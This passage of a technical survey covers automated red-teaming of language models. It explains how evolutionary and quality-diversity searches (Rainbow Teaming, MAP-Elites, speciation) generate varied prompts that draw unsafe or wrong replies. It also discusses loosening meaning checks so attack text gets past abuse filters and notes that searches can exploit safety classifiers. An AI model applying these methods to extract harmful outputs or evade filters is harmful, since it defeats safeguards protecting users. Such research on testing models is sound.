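Grammar checkers are the simplest filters. Morris and colleagues use LanguageTool, a free program that combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on unusual word sequences. It would flag "A grates, lanky flick", which TextFooler made from "A grating, emaciated flick".

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

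The sum runs over the n words of the text, and P is the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it. If every word had a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity would be 10. Garbled text scores much higher than ordinary prose, but so does correct prose full of rare terms. This is a reason to compare a variant's perplexity with its seed's instead of setting one limit for all prompts.

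*Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOPE, a tool for testing language models that review scientific papers. SCOPE rewrites a paper's abstract and checks whether the review score rises. It accepts a rewrite only if the rewrite's similarity to the original is at least 0.85 and its perplexity is at most 1.2 times the original's.

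These limits still allow overclaiming, one of SCOPE's rewriting strategies, which states a paper's contributions more strongly than the work supports. Chen, Zeng and colleagues count this as preserving the meaning because the evidence and core claims stay the same, and most of the people in their small check agreed. But a careful human reviewer might also change a score when a paper claims more, so a changed score after overclaiming is weaker evidence of a fault than one after a plain rewording.

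Grammar and perplexity checks remove broken text, which other checks may handle badly, but they don't measure whether two prompts mean the same thing. They also remove deliberate typing errors, so a tester who wants to know how a model handles misspelled questions has to switch them off.

### Asking a language model

A tester can also show both prompts to a language model and ask whether they are equivalent, as Faghih and colleagues did when they told their judge to accept only rewordings with the same assumptions. Of the checks described here, only this one lets the tester explain in words what has to stay the same. For a factual question, the tester might tell the model to accept a variant only if it has exactly the same correct answers as the seed. For a test of refusals, the tester might ask whether both prompts are attempts to obtain the same thing.

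But the judge is itself a language model, and its verdict can depend on the wording of a prompt. If the same model wrote the variant, it may also repeat its own mistake. For example, a model that treats "satellites" as a synonym for "moons" when it edits the Mars question may well do so again when it compares the two versions.

The check takes one call per variant, but running it before scoring can save calls. In the run described earlier, each new prompt needed five replies and five judgements, so each rejected variant saves ten calls. The check therefore saves more calls than it uses if it rejects more than one variant in ten.

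### Two test questions

Suppose the seed is "Which planets have moons?" The variant "Which planets have no moons?" contains every word of the seed but has the opposite list as its answer. "Around which planets do natural satellites travel?" has the same answer as the seed, though the two share only two words. The results in the table are predicted from how each check works, not measured.

| Check | "Which planets have no moons?" | "Around which planets do natural satellites travel?" |
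|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted word vectors | Gives no verdict, since no word was swapped | Gives no verdict, since the sentence has a new structure |
| Embedding similarity | Probably accepts it | Probably accepts it, perhaps with a lower score |
| BERTScore | Probably accepts it | May reject it |
| Two-way entailment, on statements | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Grammar checker | Accepts it | Accepts it |
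| Perplexity limit | Accepts it | May reject it as unusual |
| Language model as judge | Should reject it | Should accept it |

Invented numbers can illustrate the mistake BERTScore is likely to make. In the negated question, all four words of the seed have an exact match, so recall (R) is about 1. If the best match for the added word "no" scores 0.5, precision (P) is 0.9 and the BERTScore is 0.95. In the faithful paraphrase, "which" and "planets" match exactly. Suppose "moons" matches "satellites" at 0.8 and the best match for "have" scores 0.5. R is then 0.83. If "around", "do", "natural" and "travel" each score about 0.5, P is roughly 0.69 and the BERTScore is 0.75. Because the negation scores higher than the paraphrase, no threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the negation.

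Entailment is better than embedding similarity at distinguishing "These planets have moons" from "These planets have no moons", because the sentences contradict each other even though they share most of their words. But Shelar and Desell found that entailment can also link unrelated prompts, a mistake that embedding similarity seldom makes. Using both is therefore more sensible than choosing one.

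### Three ways to use a check

Once a check produces a number, the algorithm can use it as a threshold, subtract a penalty from the fitness, or treat similarity as a second goal in its own right. Consider the population at the end of the hand-worked generation, with the same invented failure scores and with invented similarities to the seed. The penalized score is

failure − λ × (1 − similarity)

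where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Prompt | Failure | Similarity | Passes a threshold of 0.90 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 4 | On the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars has how many moons? | 0.4 | 0.97 | Yes | 0.37 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Mars is a planet. It has how many moons? | 0.5 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.30 | Yes |
| The planet Mars has how mnay moons? | 0.2 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.10 | −0.20 | No |
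| Mars is a small planet with how many satellites? | 0.8 | 0.85 | No | 0.65 | 0.20 | Yes |

#### A threshold

A threshold removes the "satellites" prompt, whatever its failure score. Similarity no longer matters among the prompts that pass, so the search can move right up to the threshold, and the result depends heavily on where it is set. TextFooler allowed word swaps with a similarity as low as 0.5. When Morris and colleagues raised its thresholds to the level at which people agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

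A search that tries thousands of variants against a fixed threshold will find some that pass by mistake. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) deliberately looks for such mistakes by attacking the checks directly.

Paraphrase research uses thresholds for a slightly different purpose, to make a sentence as different as possible without losing its meaning. Bandel and colleagues trained a model to paraphrase a sentence to match requested scores for similarity of meaning, difference in sentence structure and difference in words. They measured meaning with BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings, because Sentence-BERT had been trained on their data. The same scores would not suit every sentence, since names and numbers are hard to replace. A second model therefore predicts the typical scores for each sentence, and the user requests an offset from those.

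Bandel and colleagues then tried a grid of offsets on development data and measured the average result of each. Higher similarity came with lower novelty, and requests too far from the typical values produced less novelty than moderate ones. They chose the offsets that gave the most novelty while keeping similarity at least five points out of 100 above that of an ordinary paraphrasing model.

On new sentences, their model beat the ordinary one on meaning and on both kinds of novelty in all three datasets. For questions from the WikiAnswers website, structural difference rose from 24.7 to 41.5 and similarity from 46.6 to 48.5. Judges who compared the two models' paraphrases also preferred their model's for meaning, although nearly half the votes on one dataset were ties. So a poor paraphraser can improve in both meaning and novelty, and the two goals only conflict once the easy improvements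 have been made. However, similarity on WikiAnswers rose by 1.9 points, not five. The threshold applied to an average on the development data, so it doesn't guarantee the same gain on new sentences, let alone on any single one.

#### A penalty

With a penalty, more failures can offset lower similarity. At λ = 1, the "satellites" prompt still scores highest by a wide margin, because its similarity is only 0.10 below the runner-up's while its failure score is 0.30 higher. The penalty changes the top prompt only when λ exceeds 3. Above 5, the top prompt is "Mars has how many moons?", the parent the search started from. The useful range is narrow and depends on the spread of the similarity scores, so a value of λ that works with one encoder may have no effect with another.

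Paraphrase generation needs the opposite adjustment because, as Shen and colleagues note, similarity metrics like BERTScore give very high scores to plain copies of the input. To test whether such metrics measure meaning poorly or only fail to account for novelty, they compared pairs of paraphrases that differed clearly in meaning but were almost equally distant from the input. On English tweets, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.49 overall and 0.79 on these pairs, so it tracked meaning fairly well but did not account for novelty.

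Their own measure, ParaScore, adds it. In the version that needs no reference paraphrase,

ParaScore(X, C) = Sim(X, C) + ω × DS(X, C)

X is the input, C the candidate, Sim their similarity, ω a weight, and DS a bonus that grows with the difference in wording up to a cap. The cap reflects another of their findings, that human raters mark down a near-copy but give no extra credit for further difference once the wording differs enough. Without the cap, a candidate's score could keep rising as its wording moved further from the input's. *AutoMetrics* (2025), a collection of automatic measures, still includes this version of ParaScore.

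*Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation* (2020) applies the same idea while a model generates text. It takes the probability of a paraphrase and subtracts α times its surface similarity to the input, so a larger α moves the wording further from the original. The user can change α without retraining the model, so it is easy to try several values.

#### A Pareto front

The Pareto front is the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on one goal without losing on the other. The misspelled prompt in the table is not on it, because "Mars is a planet. It has how many moons?" causes more failures and is closer to the seed. The other three prompts are on it, including the "satellites" prompt. In paraphrase generation, diversity of wording would replace failure as the goal alongside similarity.

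This design needs no λ and lets the tester see the whole tradeoff. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) uses it in HydraText, an attack on language models that treats closeness to the original as a separate objective. The paper reports edits that were harder to notice than those of existing attacks, with no loss of success, but leaves the problem of query count to later work.

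The two ends of a front are also useless. An exact copy of the seed is always on it, since nothing can be more similar, and so is the prompt with the most failures, even if it asks about something else. A tester still has to choose from the middle or combine the front with a threshold. *More Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking via Tree-Based Paraphrase Ranking* (2023) uses another method to select varied paraphrases. After an optional entailment filter, it sorts a large pool of them into a tree by their distance from the input in words and in meaning, then draws from different branches. This gives a tester both close and loose rewordings, instead of only the best by a single score.

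### Comparing with the seed

If each child prompt is compared only with the parent it was mutated from, small permitted changes can add up over generations. Suppose a prompt goes through three generations, and each child has a cosine similarity of exactly 0.9 to its parent, which is an angle of about 26 degrees. If each change is at right angles to the ones before it, the final prompt's similarity to the seed is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If all three changes point the same way, the angles add up to about 78 degrees, and the similarity is about 0.22.

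Every child passed the check in both cases. Changes in random directions would leave the similarity to the original prompt nearer to 0.73, but selection is not random. If moving in a certain direction makes the target model fail more often, children that move further in that direction get higher scores. A single word can drift in the same way, from "moons" to "satellites" to "spacecraft" to "rockets", with each word close in meaning to the one before. If each child is compared only with its parent, guaranteeing a similarity of 0.9 to the original after three steps would require a threshold of about 0.989 at each step, which would rule out most useful edits.

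Meaning can also drift along a chain of prompts when entailment is used to check each link. If A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C, but a model's scores can be slightly wrong at each link. Shelar and Desell saw chains of this kind when they grouped prompts, with intermediate prompts connecting others that were not directly similar.

SCOPE avoids the problem altogether by measuring both of its limits from the original abstract and starting each rewrite from the original. Feedback from earlier attempts influences only the choice of strategy and the instructions, so SCOPE can't build on the text of a successful rewrite. A genetic algorithm can build on successful rewrites and still compare every child with the seed. The program computes the seed's embedding once and stores it, so the comparison takes no more computation than one with the parent. But this method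 requires a single seed, so it can't be used for a child of two unrelated questions.

### Does the meaning have to stay the same?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) question whether variants must stay close to the original. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, they argue that research on attacks confuses several purposes, including revealing security problems, measuring robustness to varied input and producing extra training data. Someone trying to get an abusive message past a filter needs the filter to fail and the message to remain understandable, but doesn't care whether the text looks natural or how many letters have changed. They therefore rank success, preservation of the attacker's meaning and a low number of queries above small edits and good grammar.

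They point out that the usual restrictions can even hinder the attacker. In one of their examples, a synonym attack garbled the message by replacing "toaster" with "wassailer". Cruder edits to the same sentence, such as a space inside a word, were easier to make and kept the meaning better. They then built a simple attack from such edits and compared it with published methods on five security tasks. On four of the five, at least one published method succeeded more often. But the simple attack needed about 7 to 70 times fewer queries than BERT-Attack, the published method with the highest success rate on most of the tasks, which supports their claim that the simple attack is more practical.

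Chen, Gao and colleagues make a narrower argument than their title suggests. They still require an attack to keep the attacker's meaning, and they accept that fluent spam works better than clumsy spam. Morris and colleagues also accept that text doesn't always need to look natural, such as when readers of an illegally shared document know that someone has altered it and don't care. A red-team tester can therefore reasonably drop the limits on wording and fluency and check only that the intent is unchanged.

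When the goal is to measure robustness, an edit that changes the correct output defeats the purpose of the test, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out. The "satellites" prompt is enough for someone who only wants the model to output a number other than two, but it doesn't show how reliably the model answers the seed question. Natural wording also matters if the result is supposed to apply to ordinary users.

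Henderson and colleagues take a position in between. Instead of assuming that the output should stay the same, they expect it to change in proportion to the input, and define adversarial gain as

gain = (distance between the outputs) / (distance between the inputs)

A large edit may then cause a large change without counting as a failure. To decide how much gain is unusual, they also calculate it for pairs of ordinary texts. For news summaries, the average was about 2 for ordinary pairs and 135 for attacked ones. In one film review, an attack added the word "cheesy" and the classifier changed its verdict. The gain was 1.3, close to the ordinary level, which fits with the review really having become less favourable.

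The method suits open-ended tasks with no exact correct output, but any error in the input distance it divides by also distorts the gain. In the case of the "Gaza-Israel" government, the input distance was practically zero, and Henderson and colleagues had added 0.0001 to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. The resulting gain of 4,694 was due more to that constant than to the summarizer, and a few such cases can dominate an average. Negating a question would cause the same problem. If the embeddings of "Which planets have moons?" and "Which planets have no moons?" are almost identical, a model that correctly gives two different lists will have a very high gain.

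## How the search is kept varied

Selection on its own tends to fill a population with the descendants of one successful prompt. Suppose one prompt in a population of 50 scores 0.6, the other 49 score 0.3, and children inherit their parents' scores. Under roulette-wheel selection, a prompt that scores 0.6 has twice as many children on average as one that scores 0.3, so the ratio of better prompts to ordinary ones doubles every generation. The better prompts outnumber the rest by the sixth generation and make up about 95% of the population after ten. Mutation slows this only slightly. Most edits lower a prompt's score, so the children that keep a high score are often near-copies of their parent.

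Shelar and Desell (2026) report in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* that evolutionary searches for test prompts often collapse onto a small family of similar prompts. This hardly matters to a tester who needs a single failure, but a tester who wants coverage wastes model calls on near-copies and loses prompts that might have led to other failures. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) call such prompts stepping stones in *Rainbow Teaming*, because a prompt that works in one category may need only small changes to work in another.

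### Measuring variety

The mean pairwise dissimilarity of n prompts is the average of a dissimilarity d over all pairs:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(pᵢ, pⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

In *Incremental Speciation*, Shelar and Desell calculate it for the 50 highest-scoring prompts of a run, which form 1,225 pairs. They use a different sentence encoder from the one that guided the search, because encoders can give different results.

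Measures of word overlap are simpler. Self-BLEU calculates the share of each prompt's words, or short sequences of words, that also occur in the other prompts. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) counts single words and subtracts the result from 1, so a higher number means more variety. Samvelyan and colleagues also compress the whole set of prompts as a file, since repetitive text compresses better.

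A tester can also count topics, but a plain count ignores how unevenly the prompts fall among them. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search*, Shelar and Desell use the effective number of topics,

N₁ = exp(−Σₜ pₜ log pₜ)

where pₜ is the share of prompts on topic t. If each of four topics has 25 prompts, N₁ is 4. If one topic has 97 prompts and the other three have one each, N₁ is about 1.2.

All of these describe the prompts. Variety of responses concerns what the target model does, for example how many different wrong answers it gives.

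The measures can give conflicting results. In the table below, word variety is the share of a prompt's words that do not occur in the other three prompts, counting "Hamlet's" as "Hamlet".

| Set | Prompts | Word variety | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Who is Hamlet by? / Which playwright wrote Hamlet? / Hamlet was whose work? / Please name Hamlet's author. | 0.75 | 1 |
| B | What is the largest planet? / What is the largest mammal? / What is the largest desert? / What is the largest bank? | 0.20 | 4 |

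Set A varies more in wording, and set B varies more in topic. A tester who wants to know whether phrasing matters needs a set like A, and one who wants coverage needs a set like B. If the model answers "Shakespeare" to all four prompts in set A, that set has no variety in its responses.

### Rewarding what is new

Novelty search, a method that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, replaces the usual score, or supplements it, with distance from behaviour that the search has already found. In its usual form, the algorithm does the following with each new prompt:

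1. Record the behaviour it draws out, as a number or a list of numbers.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours on record.
3. Average the distances to them. The result is the prompt's novelty.
4. Favour prompts with high novelty as parents, and add their behaviour to the record.

In the Mars example, let the behaviour be the number in the reply, with k = 2. If the replies so far are 2, 2 and 1, a new wording that gets the reply "two" has a novelty of 0. One that gets "none" is at distance 1 from the nearest reply and 2 from the next, so its novelty is 1.5. The next wording that gets "none" has a novelty of only 0.5, and a third has 0. A failure therefore has no novelty once the search has found it a few times, so prompts descended from it can't take over the population.

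But novelty alone would soon lead the search away from Mars, because "How many days are there in a year?" draws the reply "365" and has a novelty of 363. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that trained a language model to write test prompts and added a reward for novelty to a failure score.

### Keeping the best prompt in each cell

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), keeps prompts varied by dividing them into a grid and having each compete only with others in the same cell. To form the grid, the tester chooses features, such as topic and length, and divides each into categories or ranges. Each cell holds one prompt, its elite. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019) contrasts MAP-Elites with methods that require the user to define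 a distance between behaviours.

The algorithm picks an elite at random, edits it, scores the result and works out which cell it belongs to. It puts the new prompt there if the cell is empty or the prompt scores higher than the current elite. In the example of the 50 prompts, copies of the one that scored 0.6 could no longer replace the rest, because they would all land in the same cell.

A prompt's descendants can still spread through the grid if they change just enough to enter other cells. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the elites, the best solutions in each cell, often share many features. A full grid of prompts may therefore contain many versions of the same trick.

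Testers usually report coverage (the share of cells filled) and the QD-Score (the sum of the elites' scores). Three elites scoring 0.9 each give the same QD-Score, 2.7, as nine scoring 0.3 each, so the QD-Score should be reported with coverage. A cell may be empty because no prompt fits it or because the search failed to find one.

### The grid in Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues adapted MAP-Elites to prompts. For safety tests, their grid has ten categories of risk, such as fraud, on one axis and ten styles of request, such as slang or role play, on the other. Each iteration has five steps:

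1. Pick a parent at random from the grid, and pick a different cell for its child. The choice favours cells with low scores. Each drop of 0.1 in a cell's score makes it about 2.7 times as likely.
2. Have a language model rewrite the parent once for each axis, first to fit the cell's category of risk and then to fit its style.
3. Discard the child if its wording is too close to the parent's, with a BLEU score of 0.6 as the limit.
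4. Send the child to the target model.
5. If the cell is empty, store the child. Otherwise, show a judge the target's replies to the child and to the elite, and keep the prompt that drew the more unsafe reply.

Ordinary MAP-Elites makes a child first and then finds its cell, because in most problems nobody can predict which cell an edit will lead to. A language model can instead write a prompt to fit a cell chosen in advance. This avoids running a classifier and the errors it would make, but no step checks that the child fits its cell, so a prompt stored under "slang" may contain no slang.

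Unlike the checks on meaning described earlier, the similarity filter rejects children that are too similar to their parent, and nothing rejects those that are too different. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter, the search reused its strongest prompts across many cells, and Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The filter discarded about 24% of the children and modestly reduced the share of successful prompts, from 99% to 92%.

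The judge compares two replies instead of scoring each one, partly because no child can beat an elite that already has the maximum score of 1.0. In a version that replaced the judge with a safety classifier's scores, the classifier rated the final prompts as more successful but GPT-4 rated them as less successful, which suggests that the search exploited the classifier. To reduce the judge's own errors, the standard version takes the majority of several votes and swaps the order of the replies.

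#### One update with trivia questions

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the method to find trivia questions that a small model gets wrong. The axes are topic, question word and length. A question scores 1 if the judge rates it factual and rates a larger model's answer above the small model's. The algorithm stores any other question with a score of 0.1 if its cell is empty, and otherwise discards it. The following update applies their rules to invented questions and replies.

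| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Parent | What is the largest moon of Saturn? |
| Chosen cell | Travel and geography, "when", long |
| Change of topic | What is the tallest tower in Paris? |
| Change of question word | When did the tallest tower in Paris open? |
| Change of length | When did the Eiffel Tower, the tallest tower in Paris, first open to the public? |
| Similarity filter | Passes, since it shares almost no words with the parent |
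| Replies | Small model: 1899. Larger model: 1889. |
| Score | 1 |

Suppose the cell already holds a question that the small model answered correctly and that scored 0.1. The Eiffel Tower question replaces it. If the small model had also said 1889, the algorithm would have discarded the Eiffel Tower question because the cell was occupied. The question about Saturn stays in its own cell either way.

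The child prompt is an entirely different question from its parent, so this grid yields a range of questions rather than rewordings of one. To study the phrasing of one question, a tester could keep the topic fixed, use style and length as the axes, and compare every child with the seed prompt.

The score also depends on the larger model being right and the question being clear. One published example asks where someone first proposed a famous equation about gravity, without naming the equation. It scored 1 because the small model answered "Galileo" and the larger one answered "Cambridge".

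The designer's choice of axes limits what a grid can preserve. The trivia grid has no axis for false assumptions, so a question that contains one must compete for a cell with ordinary questions of the same topic, form and length. A search could fill every cell without keeping any such questions. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their axes are fixed in advance and that the number of cells limits how many prompts a run can produce.

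### Grouping prompts into species

Speciation needs no axes, because it groups whatever prompts the search produces into species. Shelar and Desell's algorithm normally picks a species at random and takes both parents from it, so a large species has no advantage over a small one. When the best score stalls, the algorithm takes one parent from each of three random species. If a species keeps supplying parents for seven generations without improving, the algorithm stops using it.

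Leader-follower grouping builds each species around its highest-scoring member, the leader. The algorithm takes new prompts in order of score and finds the nearest prompt to each among the existing leaders and the ungrouped prompts. If the nearest prompt is within a set distance, the new prompt joins its species if it is a leader, or forms a new species with it if it is ungrouped. Otherwise the new prompt remains ungrouped. When a prompt scores higher than its leader, it becomes the new leader, and the algorithm removes members that are too far from it. The algorithm also merges species whose leaders are close and limits each species to 25 members.

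Density-based grouping uses an incremental form of DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, and has no leaders. A prompt is a core if enough prompts, counting itself, lie within a set distance of it. Cores within that distance of each other belong to the same species, and so do any other prompts within that distance of a core. A new prompt close to two species can therefore merge them.

Consider four questions, each of which differs from the one before by a single word:

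- How many moons does Mars have?
- How many satellites does Mars have?
- How many satellites does NASA have?
- How many employees does NASA have?

Suppose consecutive questions among the four are 0.08 apart, all other pairs are at least 0.20 apart, and the limit is 0.10. If the scores fall from the first question to the last, leader-follower grouping makes one species about Mars and another about NASA. The third question can't join the first species because it is too far from the leader, even though it is close to the second question. Density-based grouping with a minimum of two puts all four in one species, because each question is close to the next and the algorithm never compares the first with the last.

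Shelar and Desell tested both methods on 3,139 prompts from earlier runs. With density-based grouping and sentence embeddings, 1.7% of the grouped prompts were off the main topic of their species. With entailment scores instead of embeddings, 81% were off topic, and a single species held 96% of the grouped prompts. Leader-follower grouping with the same entailment scores put only 6.6% off topic. Density-based grouping did worse with these scores because the entailment model linked some unrelated prompts, and the grouping joined whole topics through those links.

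Leader-follower grouping can have the opposite problem, splitting similar prompts into too many species. With embeddings and the same distance limit, it made 356 species, while density-based grouping made 167. The number of species is therefore a poor measure of variety, since ten species may all contain rewordings of one question. In Shelar and Desell's full runs, more species did not consistently mean more varied top prompts, and the variety of the top 50 fell during the search under every method.

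### Different wording, same behaviour

The four Hamlet questions could belong to four species and still draw the same answer. One way to deal with this is to include the response in the distance, as Shelar and Desell do in *Diversifying Toxicity Search*:

d = 0.7 × d_prompt + 0.3 × d_response

Here d_prompt is the distance between the prompts' embeddings, and d_response compares the replies on eight scores from a moderation service, such as toxicity. Suppose two prompts have nearly the same wording (d_prompt = 0.05) but draw very different replies (d_response = 0.80). Their combined distance is 0.275, which is above the 0.25 limit for joining a species, so they would be in different species. A limit on wording alone would put them together.

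The drawback is that the species then depend on the target model and the moderation service, so the same prompts may be grouped differently when either changes. Shelar and Desell left the response out of their later comparison to study the effect of wording alone. Eight moderation scores also describe a reply only coarsely, so two different wrong answers about Mars would look the same if both were polite.

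Wang and colleagues argue that neither word overlap nor embedding distance ensures that two prompts represent different kinds of attack. They return to a grid, with 14 categories of risk and 11 styles, but use judges to place each prompt. One judge reads the prompt and the reply to find the category of risk, and another reads the prompt to find its style. A prompt's position therefore depends partly on the target model's reply, and a prompt that misses its intended cell doesn't count as filling it.

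### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues also train language models to write the prompts, instead of evolving the prompts alone. They ask a model for a prompt in a particular cell and reward it by

reward = P(right category) × P(right style) × P(unsafe reply)

averaged over replies. Suppose a model is supposed to use slang, and its prompt draws a reply that is unsafe with probability 0.9 and in the right category with probability 0.8, but the style judge gives slang a probability of only 0.1. The reward is 0.072. Repeating one effective style therefore earns little when the request is for another.

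The styles are divided among four such models. Every 400 training steps, the algorithm gives each model in turn the unassigned style it produces most often, until every style is assigned. Each cell holds many prompts, and once it is full, a new prompt replaces the lowest-scoring one. The designer still chooses the categories and styles, and the rewards are reliable only if the judges' labels are accurate.

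Dang and colleagues keep the evolutionary search of Rainbow Teaming but also store many prompts per cell. They add a prompt, without replacing any others, if a judge gives the reply to it a probability above 0.6 of being unsafe. Scoring each prompt separately makes this practical, because scoring 20 new prompts takes 20 judgements, while comparing them with 50 stored ones would take 1,000 comparisons. But a fixed threshold gives up the comparison that Samvelyan and colleagues introduced to keep the search from exploiting a single score.

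Against one target model, this produced about 10,400 prompts, compared with 100 in the original method's grid. Dang and colleagues report that variety stayed about the same. However, Self-BLEU is slow to calculate on large sets, so they measured variety on a version that keeps only the best prompt in each cell, which leaves out most of the extra prompts. Their similarity filter selects dissimilar candidates within each batch, so near-copies from different rounds could still accumulate.

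*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) replaces the grid's cells with a limited number of points in the space of features and assigns each text to the nearest point. A grid with six axes of ten ranges each would have a million cells, far more than any search could fill. The method is meant to generate varied code and stories rather than test a model, but the problem is general. Some of the axes are explicit, such as sentiment and readability for stories. The others come from sentence embeddings of the output, reduced to two dimensions. This makes the result less dependent on the designer's categories, though the designer still chooses the encoder and the 1,000 sample texts that determine the reduction.

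Guo and colleagues also retest their elites from time to time to catch scores that were high by chance. Without retesting, a prompt that succeeds once by luck can keep better prompts out of its grid cell for the rest of the run.

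## Experiments on paraphrasing with a single model

Archives and species can only preserve variety that mutation has already produced. When a language model carries out the mutations, that variety depends partly on the model's tendencies when rewriting text. Researchers can study these tendencies without searching for failures, by having a model repeatedly rewrite its own output from a starting text and tracking how the text changes.

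### Fifteen rounds of paraphrasing

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight language models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama and Qwen families, paraphrase 1,000 English sentences written by people. The models paraphrased each sentence for 15 rounds, always starting from the previous paraphrase. The texts settled into alternating between two groups of similar wordings, rather than moving further from the original with every round. For example, when paraphrasing a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate, GPT-4o mini wrote "in this way" and "serves as a safeguard" in rounds 7 and 9, but "in this manner" and "acts as a protection" in round 8.

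Their measure of this pattern, the 2-periodicity degree, compares each text with the one from two rounds before:

τ = 1 − (1 / (M − 2)) × Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), summed from i = 3 to M

Tᵢ is the text after round i, M is the number of rounds, and d is an edit distance from 0 for identical texts to 1. On the English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. A text that stopped changing would also have a τ of 1, so a high τ alone does not prove a cycle. The distances between all pairs of rounds do show one, because texts from even rounds resemble each other more than they resemble texts from odd rounds.

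Wang, Li and colleagues say the cycle arises because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model that favors certain phrasings will keep returning to them. The models also assigned higher probabilities to their output as the rounds went on. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased whole paragraphs, its perplexity settled at about 1.19, or a probability of roughly 84% for each word or word fragment. Other reversible tasks gave similar results. Translating a text back and forth between two languages had a τ of 0.87, so back-translation probably has the same weakness as a mutation operator.

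The selection rule makes the cycles look stronger than they would be in an ordinary search. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the researchers passed the most probable one to the next round. This favors predictable wording, which encourages repetition. When they chose among the candidates at random, τ fell with little loss of meaning. Choosing improbable candidates also lowered τ, but those paraphrases kept less of the original meaning.

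They then tried to break the cycle in other ways.

| Change to the procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Alternate between four models | The cycle remains |
| Pick one of four instructions at random each round | The cycle remains |
| Demand more varied grammar and sentence structure | τ falls from 0.80 to 0.67 |
| Raise the temperature, which makes word choice more random | Texts differ more but still cycle, and further increases produce nonsense |
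| Replace 5% of the text with synonyms after each round | τ falls from 0.77 to 0.73 |
| Insert or delete words in 5% of the text | τ falls from 0.77 to 0.66 |
| Swap words in 5% of the text | τ falls from 0.77 to 0.62 |
| Show the model the previous version as well and ask for something different from both | A three-step cycle replaces the two-step one |

Alternating models fails because the models share biases. Paraphrases by other models became more and more predictable to Llama 3 8B over the rounds. A model's next rewrite mostly undoes synonym replacements, which matters for genetic algorithms that mix word-level edits with rewriting by a model. Even asking for varied grammar has a limited effect. A τ of 0.67 means that texts two rounds apart differ by 0.33 on average, whereas a text and its direct paraphrase differ by 0.68.

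However, models with stronger cycles tended to preserve the meaning better, at least as measured by embedding similarity. A mutator that returns to the same few safe phrasings has fewer chances to change the question.

### Three hundred mutations of a program

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) ran much longer chains, but they mutated short computer programs instead of prompts. The programs steer an agent around a grid. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite received a program and an instruction to mutate it, and any valid result became the next program in the chain. Using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, they ran 150 chains of 300 mutations each.

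The researchers counted distinct programs and distinct structural forms. A structural form leaves out details such as which direction the agent checks and what it does next. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left; otherwise, move forward" and "if there is a hazard on the right, stay put; otherwise, turn right" are different programs with the same form.

| Mutation operator | Distinct programs per chain | Distinct structural forms per chain |
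|---|---|---|
| Language model | Fewer than 100 in 71% of chains | Fewer than 20 in 87% of chains, with a median of about 10 |
| Classical random mutation | About 270 | About 143 |

In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a form the chain had already visited. Many chains ended up in short cycles, often between two programs. The classical operator, which replaces a randomly chosen part of the program with a randomly generated one, used the same programming language and starting programs, so the model's repetition did not come from a shortage of possible programs.

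The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Gurkan and colleagues ran 30 further chains with each of four instructions. Asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 269 distinct programs and 140 forms on average, about as many as random mutation. Asking for a program with "a small mutation applied" produced 52 programs but only 1.7 forms. Asking for "minor but meaningful" changes produced 6 forms, and asking for a "slightly restructured" program produced 16.

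This narrowness may be partly due to the instructions, since three of the four asked for modest changes. The random operator can also replace a large part of a program at once, so the two operators may differ in the size of their changes as well as in their variety. But small, varied changes should eventually add up to new structures, and in most chains they did not. The researchers also could not easily predict which instructions would work, because wordings that seemed to mean the same thing sometimes gave very different results.

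Variety also differed among the seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six distinct programs, all with one form, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 forms. Both models tested with and without reasoning produced more varied output with it. Each combination of model and instruction had only one chain, so the ranking is tentative. Still, a tester who uses a current reasoning model as the mutator may see much less convergence than these averages suggest.

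The numbers do not carry over to prompts, because the programming language has only 17 basic elements, far fewer than English has words, and prompts have no agreed equivalent of a structural form. The count also does not measure what the programs do, so two programs with the same form may behave quite differently. The kind of repetition probably does carry over, since Wang, Li and colleagues also found short cycles and mostly superficial changes in ordinary sentences. Gurkan and colleagues recommend running a chain without selection to find out whether an instruction keeps producing new forms, and someone testing prompts could do this before starting an expensive search.

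### What an evolutionary search inherits

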